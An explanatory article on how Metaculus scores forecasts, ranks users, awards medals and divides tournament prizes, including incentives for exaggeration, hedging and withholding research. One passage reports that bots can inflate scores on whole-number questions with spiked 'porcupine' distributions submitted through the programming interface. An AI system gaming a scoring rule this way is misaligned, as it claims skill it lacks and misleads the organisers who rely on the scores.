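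Partway through the first round, in September 2024, Metaculus found that one of its bots ranked 40th among the bots but first in head-to-head scores against the Pros. The bot had given a 1% chance to a music award result that then happened, while the median bot forecast was 62%, and it lost 383 points on that question. The Pros had not forecast on the question, so it did not count in the head-to-head ranking. Metaculus attributed the difference between the rankings mostly to noise. Its current leaderboard of models converts head-to-head scores into a skill score, which Metaculus says allows a fair comparison between models that answered different questions.

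Bots also compete directly with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a regular tournament on the main site. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, as reported in *AI Forecasting in 2026*. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 human entrants, but only 33rd of the 54 who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Most entrants answer few questions and so collect few points, which makes the first comparison flattering. More elaborate bots do better. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, which was still running. (He works with a company that makes one such agent.)

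### Scoring a curve by its height at the outcome

On continuous questions, both new scores, like the old points, depend only on the curve's height at the outcome. Metaculus calls such a score local and one that uses the whole curve global, and both kinds can be proper.

The users Metaculus surveyed were split between local and global scores. Many found it counterintuitive that a local score doesn't reward near misses. But global scores are more complicated, and many people found their results strange when a forecast has two peaks. Suppose a forecaster puts half their probability at 2 and half at 8. Under the continuous ranked probability score, a common global rule, they would get the same score whether the answer was 2, 5 or 8, even though they had ruled out 5.

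The bot tournaments have since exposed another weakness of local scoring. Some continuous questions can only have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. A forecaster can raise their score on these by putting narrow spikes at the whole numbers and nothing in between, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". If the spikes cover a fifth of the range, the curve is five times as high at every possible answer, which adds about 80 points to the Baseline score even though the forecaster knows no more about deliveries. Bots can submit such a curve through the site's programming interface, while people have to draw theirs by clicking on a screen.

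When Metaculus finds a question like this, it converts the question to the discrete format, which is meant for questions with up to about 200 possible answers. The Airbus question had 152, one for each number from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher. The score then depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer, so the spikes no longer help.

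## Leaderboards, medals and prize money

Each Baseline or Peer score measures one person's performance on one question. To rank people, Metaculus has to combine scores from different sets of questions, and how it does this affects which questions people answer and sometimes what they forecast.

### Two accuracy rankings

Because the Baseline Accuracy leaderboard uses a sum, someone who averages +13 on 400 questions, for a total of 5,200, ranks above someone who averages +40 on 50 questions, for a total of 2,000. Metaculus chose a sum deliberately. When it announced the leaderboard, it said it wanted to keep one of the most appealing features of points, that every additional accurate forecast raised a user's total.

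For Peer Accuracy, Metaculus first tried a plain average, but the top users had forecast on fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions. Nearly all the new leaders had answered between 30 and 40, and when Metaculus moved the threshold, the top places went to users just above the new one. Luck would produce this pattern, because an average over few questions varies more than an average over many. The 30-question threshold also completely excluded anyone who had answered 29.

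The version launched in November 2023 had no threshold. If a user had forecast on fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus added imaginary questions with a score of 0 to reach 40. Five questions at +60 then averaged 7.5, less than 40 questions at +10. A few lucky guesses were no longer enough to reach the top, and one question more or less made little difference.

Metaculus revised the formula in 2024. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, it is now

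Peer Accuracy = sum of Peer scores / sum of coverages

with the sum of coverages treated as 30 if it is lower. A fully covered question adds 1 to that sum, and a half-covered one adds 0.5. Five fully covered questions at +60 therefore give 300/30, or +10.

The revision removed a penalty for joining questions late. Suppose a user has averaged +20 on 40 fully covered questions. They join another halfway through and score +20 at every moment from then on, but the zeros from the first half reduce their score to +10. A plain average would fall to 810/41, or 19.8. The new formula gives 810/40.5, which is still 20.

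But an average can still deter people from forecasting. If the same user expects only +5 on a new question, answering it would lower their average to about 19.6, even though they expect to beat the other forecasters. This mostly affects established users, because the denominator is fixed below a total coverage of 30, so answering any question with a positive expected score should raise the average.

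The new formula also gives people a reason to withdraw from a question once they have lost their edge. Suppose our user scores +40 for the first half of a question, and then everyone else catches up. They add 20 points to their total whether they stay or withdraw at the halfway point. Staying adds a coverage of 1 and leaves their average at 20, while withdrawing adds a coverage of only 0.5 and raises their average to about 20.2.

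Metaculus has acknowledged that people who care only about Peer Accuracy may skip questions. It raised the idea of letting users decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question should count towards their average. This would let them contribute to questions where they have little edge, but they could also build their average entirely from their favourite subjects.

### Medals

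Metaculus awards medals for the two accuracy rankings, for each tournament, and for comments and question writing. The top 1% get gold, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. However small the field, the first three finishers get at least gold, silver and bronze, respectively. Metaculus limited medals to the top 5% because some forecasters in the top 10% of past rankings seemed to have been lucky or not to have tried very hard. It also awarded medals retroactively, back to the site's founding.

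The number of medals these percentages yield depends on who counts as a participant. For the accuracy medals, participants are everyone who forecast on any public question in the period, and for a tournament, everyone who forecast on at least one of its questions. For the comment medals, they are everyone who posted a public comment in the period, and for question writing, everyone with a public question that attracted forecasts in the period. Casual users therefore increase the number of medals and make them easier to win. The spring 2026 Metaculus Cup had enough human entrants for about 56 medals, but fewer participants than that forecast on over three quarters of the questions.

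Metaculus ranks users' comments and questions by an h-index, which academics use for publications. A user has an h-index of 10 for comments if they have written at least 10 comments with at least 10 upvotes each. One comment with 100 upvotes gives an h-index of 1, and 50 comments with 2 upvotes each give an h-index of 2. Metaculus chose this measure because total upvotes would reward posting many weak comments, and average upvotes would discourage people from writing more.

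A fractional part breaks ties. Someone with two comments at 2 upvotes each needs five more upvotes to reach an h-index of 3. They need one more on each of those comments and three on another. If they have received three of these five, their score is 2.6. For question writing, Metaculus replaces upvotes with the number of forecasters on each question, divided by 10. Metaculus restarts the count each year, so a writer whose 20 questions each attract 200 forecasters a year scores 20 every year.

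### Time periods and far-off questions

Accuracy medals cover periods of 1, 2, 5, 10 or more years, and each question counts towards only one period. Metaculus assigns it to the shortest period in which it opens, is scheduled to close and resolves. The question can resolve up to 100 days after the period ends, since some answers take time to become known. Official GDP figures, for example, often come out about three months after the end of the year. Using separate periods lets newcomers start afresh every January and separates short-range from long-range forecasting. Metaculus considered medals for three and six months, but there were too few questions and luck had too much influence on the results.

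A question that closes early stays in its original period. Metaculus explains why with an example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolving No after five years. A forecaster who predicts 99% on all ten looks very accurate a week later, when five have resolved Yes. The forecast is shown to be far too high when the other five resolve No after five years. If the early resolutions counted towards a one-year medal, this forecaster could win it.

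The drawback is that long-range forecasters have to wait. Suppose a question about when general AI will arrive opened in 2020 and is scheduled to close in 2100. If general AI doesn't arrive this century, most of the forecasters will die before the question is scored. If it arrives in 2030, the question still belongs to a leaderboard period that ends in 2100 or later. A forecaster who had a Peer score of +40 throughout those ten years would get +5 for the question, because the other 70 years count as zeros. Peer Accuracy corrects for this by dividing by coverage, but the question then has only an eighth of the usual weight.

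This can affect what people predict as well as how hard they try. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, another forecasting platform, about a question on whether the US government would sue one of three technology companies. The forecaster said a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would come only years later, when they probably wouldn't care. Someone who ignores the No case entirely does best by predicting nearly 100%. Similarly, a person who cares only about scores they will receive this decade has a reason to predict that general AI will arrive early.

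Prediction markets partly solve the problem of rewarding long-range forecasts, as Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten. A trader who is right about the climate in 2121 can sell at a profit in 2031 if the evidence has moved the price by then, but Metaculus users have nothing to sell. Alexander suggested looking at what people with good short-term records say about the distant future, or paying them a flat fee. Both suggestions assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, which is hard to check. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, noted in a study of forecasting records that few public, scored forecasts look more than about a year ahead.

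### How tournaments divide the money

Until March 2024, Metaculus divided tournament prize pools in proportion to each entrant's "take":

take = e^(sum of Relative scores) × coverage

Metaculus calculated prizes using a natural-log version of the Relative score. If neither the forecast nor the median changed during a question, e raised to that score equaled the forecaster's probability for the right answer divided by the median's. These ratios multiplied across questions, so someone who gave the right answer 1.5 times the median's probability on five questions multiplied their take by about 7.6.

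In an example from Metaculus (2022) with a $1,000 pool, the best forecaster had a score of 1.85 and coverage of 75%, for a take of 4.78 and a prize of $779. A bot that copied the median whenever it was visible had a score of 0 and coverage of 42%, and still won $68. To prevent this, organisers could give extra weight to coverage while the median is hidden. If only that period counted, the bot would have zero coverage and win nothing. A smarter bot could enter 50% while the median was hidden and copy it afterwards. Metaculus estimated from two past tournaments that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question would have put such a bot in the bottom half.

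Metaculus based this rule on the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of their money a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. An honest forecast maximizes the expected logarithm of a forecaster's take, but not the expected take itself. Suppose the median is 50% and a forecaster believes 60%. Stating 60% multiplies their take by 1.2 after a Yes and 0.8 after a No, or 1.04 on average. Stating 99% multiplies it by 1.98 after a Yes and 0.02 after a No, or 1.20 on average. So an entrant with a small share of the pool who wanted the most money on average should have exaggerated. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* analyses a related way of sharing a fixed pool through Kelly-style bets, which isn't proper either.

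Under the simpler rule introduced in March 2024, Metaculus adds up each entrant's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0, and ranks entrants by the total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing, and the rest share the pool in proportion to the square of their totals. Suppose two entrants finish on 1,000 and 500 and everyone else finishes below zero. The squares of the two positive totals are 1,000,000 and 250,000, so the first entrant gets 80% of the pool and the second gets 20%.

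One reason for the change, according to Sylvain, in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, was that a single user had sometimes won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early. Metaculus tested several alternatives on past tournaments, as described by Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*. Paying in proportion to the total itself spread the money too thinly. Squaring the Peer total struck a better balance:

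| | Old rule | Squared Peer total |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the best forecaster | 41% | 21% |
| Average share of the top ten | 61% | 73% |
| Prize kept by a good forecaster who joins halfway | 39% | 25% |

These shares assume that people would have made the same forecasts under either rule. Metaculus also considered squaring the Baseline total, but very easy questions would then have affected the prizes. If everyone forecasts 99.9% on five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, a Baseline total of 1,200 becomes 1,700 and its square doubles, while Peer totals stay the same.

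Since June 2025, Metaculus has not paid prizes below $50 and has given that money to higher-ranked entrants instead. It can also reduce the weight of closely related questions so that one lucky guess about an event doesn't count several times. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) proposed similar weights for comparing bots with professionals.

### Is the squared rule proper?

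Metaculus now describes the rule as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. In April 2024, it called the rule effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters, and admitted that people with totals near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by making their forecasts more extreme. The formula hasn't changed since, so that caveat should still apply.

Squaring rewards risk. If a forecaster has a total of T from other questions and gets x on this one, the square of the new total is T² + 2Tx + x². The middle term rewards honesty, because x is a Peer score. The last term rewards large scores, whether positive or negative. It matters much more when T is near zero than when T is large, and a forecaster near zero also can't lose much, because negative totals count as zero.

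Suppose everyone else says 50% on the last open question and a forecaster believes 60%. Their expected squared total is:

| Total from other questions | Says 60% | Says 80% | Says 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 1,325 | 2,800 |
| 200 | 41,204 | 41,303 | 43,194 |
| 1,000 | 1,004,426 | 987,782 | 833,026 |

A forecaster with 1,000 points does best by saying about 61%, which is close enough to the honest forecast of 60%. For a forecaster with 0 points, the expected prize is 14 times as large from saying 99% as from saying 60%, though still tiny compared with the leader's. Even a forecaster with 200 points raises their expected prize by about 5% by saying 99%.

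But forecasters usually don't know how their other questions will turn out. My result changes if a forecaster expects a total of 0 points from those questions, with a standard deviation of 300.

The best forecast is then about 67%, which raises the expected prize by only about 0.3% over a forecast of 60%. So Metaculus's claim is reasonable for leaders and for anyone with many questions still open. It is weakest near the end of a tournament, for people who know their total is low. The $50 minimum probably adds to their incentive to gamble, since someone on course for $30 has no prize money to lose.

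### Prizes for the top few places

Fixed prizes for the top places distort forecasts more. Metaculus hosted one such contest, the ACX 2024 Prediction Contest, which paid each of the top five between $200 and $1,000. Metaculus said on the contest page that its other tournaments divide their prizes differently, in line with proper scoring rules.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with prizes for the top three, using five continuous questions and Metaculus's scoring rule. One forecaster knew the true probability distribution for every question, and 30 rivals made errors of various sizes. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These were the best results from many simulation settings, so they probably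 overstate the gain slightly. The incentive to distort any one forecast was much weaker with ten or more questions. But in another simulation, with 100 entrants and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some less accurate groups did so about 15% of the time.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, who modelled what his competitors were likely to submit and then chose the entry with the best chance of a prize. The paper also proves that no competition that picks a single winner without using chance can always give people a strict incentive to forecast honestly.

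Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the scores come from a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as a reversed Brier score. The part in brackets works like a Peer score, so the best way to raise one's chance of winning is to be honest. But nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters would win at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins.

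Neither version works with an unbounded log score. Metaculus's log score is bounded because the site limits extreme probabilities, so Metaculus could in principle rescale it to run from 0 to 1. But the range would have to include the score for a 0.1% forecast on something that happened, so ordinary differences in skill would barely change anyone's chances.

Adding more questions to a winner-take-all contest doesn't always make forecasters honest. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert who knows the true probabilities and faces rivals who forecast about 50% on every question. With enough questions, the expert is far ahead and is more likely to win if they protect that lead by moving their forecasts towards their rivals', for example by forecasting 30% when the true probability is 10%. The paper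 also shows that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about what the other will forecast.

Metaculus's squared rule for prize money gives a leader no reason to protect a lead by hedging, because a bigger lead earns more money. But medals depend on rank, so near the end of a period, a forecaster just outside the top 1% has a reason to gamble, while one just inside it has a reason to stay close to the crowd.

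### Sharing what you know

Peer scores already give forecasters a reason to keep their research private, and prize money strengthens it. Suppose a forecaster posts a good argument that moves half of their rivals from 50% to 60%. If the event happens, the forecaster's Peer score will be about 9 points lower than if they hadn't posted it.

Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten users on Metaculus commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast on, and three of them on less than 6%. The tenth commented on 60%. Those nine may just have been busy, but one top-ten forecaster said they had begun to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because they realized it was better for them not to share. The organisers of a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes eventually required at least three comments from each participant.

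Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast, so that helping others also helps them. This works only if the score directly sets the amount paid. If it instead determines shares of a fixed pool, forecasters again lose when their rivals gain. Sponsors usually want to know in advance how much they will spend, which favors a fixed pool.

Metaculus has taken a simpler approach and rewards comments separately. Besides awarding comment medals, it set aside part of the Metaculus Cup's $5,000 prize pool for the ten best comments. A well-reasoned comment can win even if its prediction turns out to be wrong. The prizes pay people to explain their reasoning, but a forecaster with valuable information may still earn more by keeping it private until the question closes.

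### Whether a high rank predicts later accuracy

According to its *Leaderboards* page, Metaculus uses these rankings to select its professional forecasters. This makes sense only if people who did well in the past tend to keep doing well, and there is good evidence from other forecasting competitions that they do. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared past performance with psychological test results as predictors of future accuracy. The tests were useful when forecasters had only a short record, but past performance became the better predictor as more results came in.

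This supports Metaculus's decision to pull short records towards zero, but it doesn't show whether 30 fully covered questions are enough. The success of Metaculus's professionals against bots doesn't show this either, because that comparison didn't include lower-ranked people. A more direct test would check how well users' Peer Accuracy in one year predicts their Peer Accuracy in the next.
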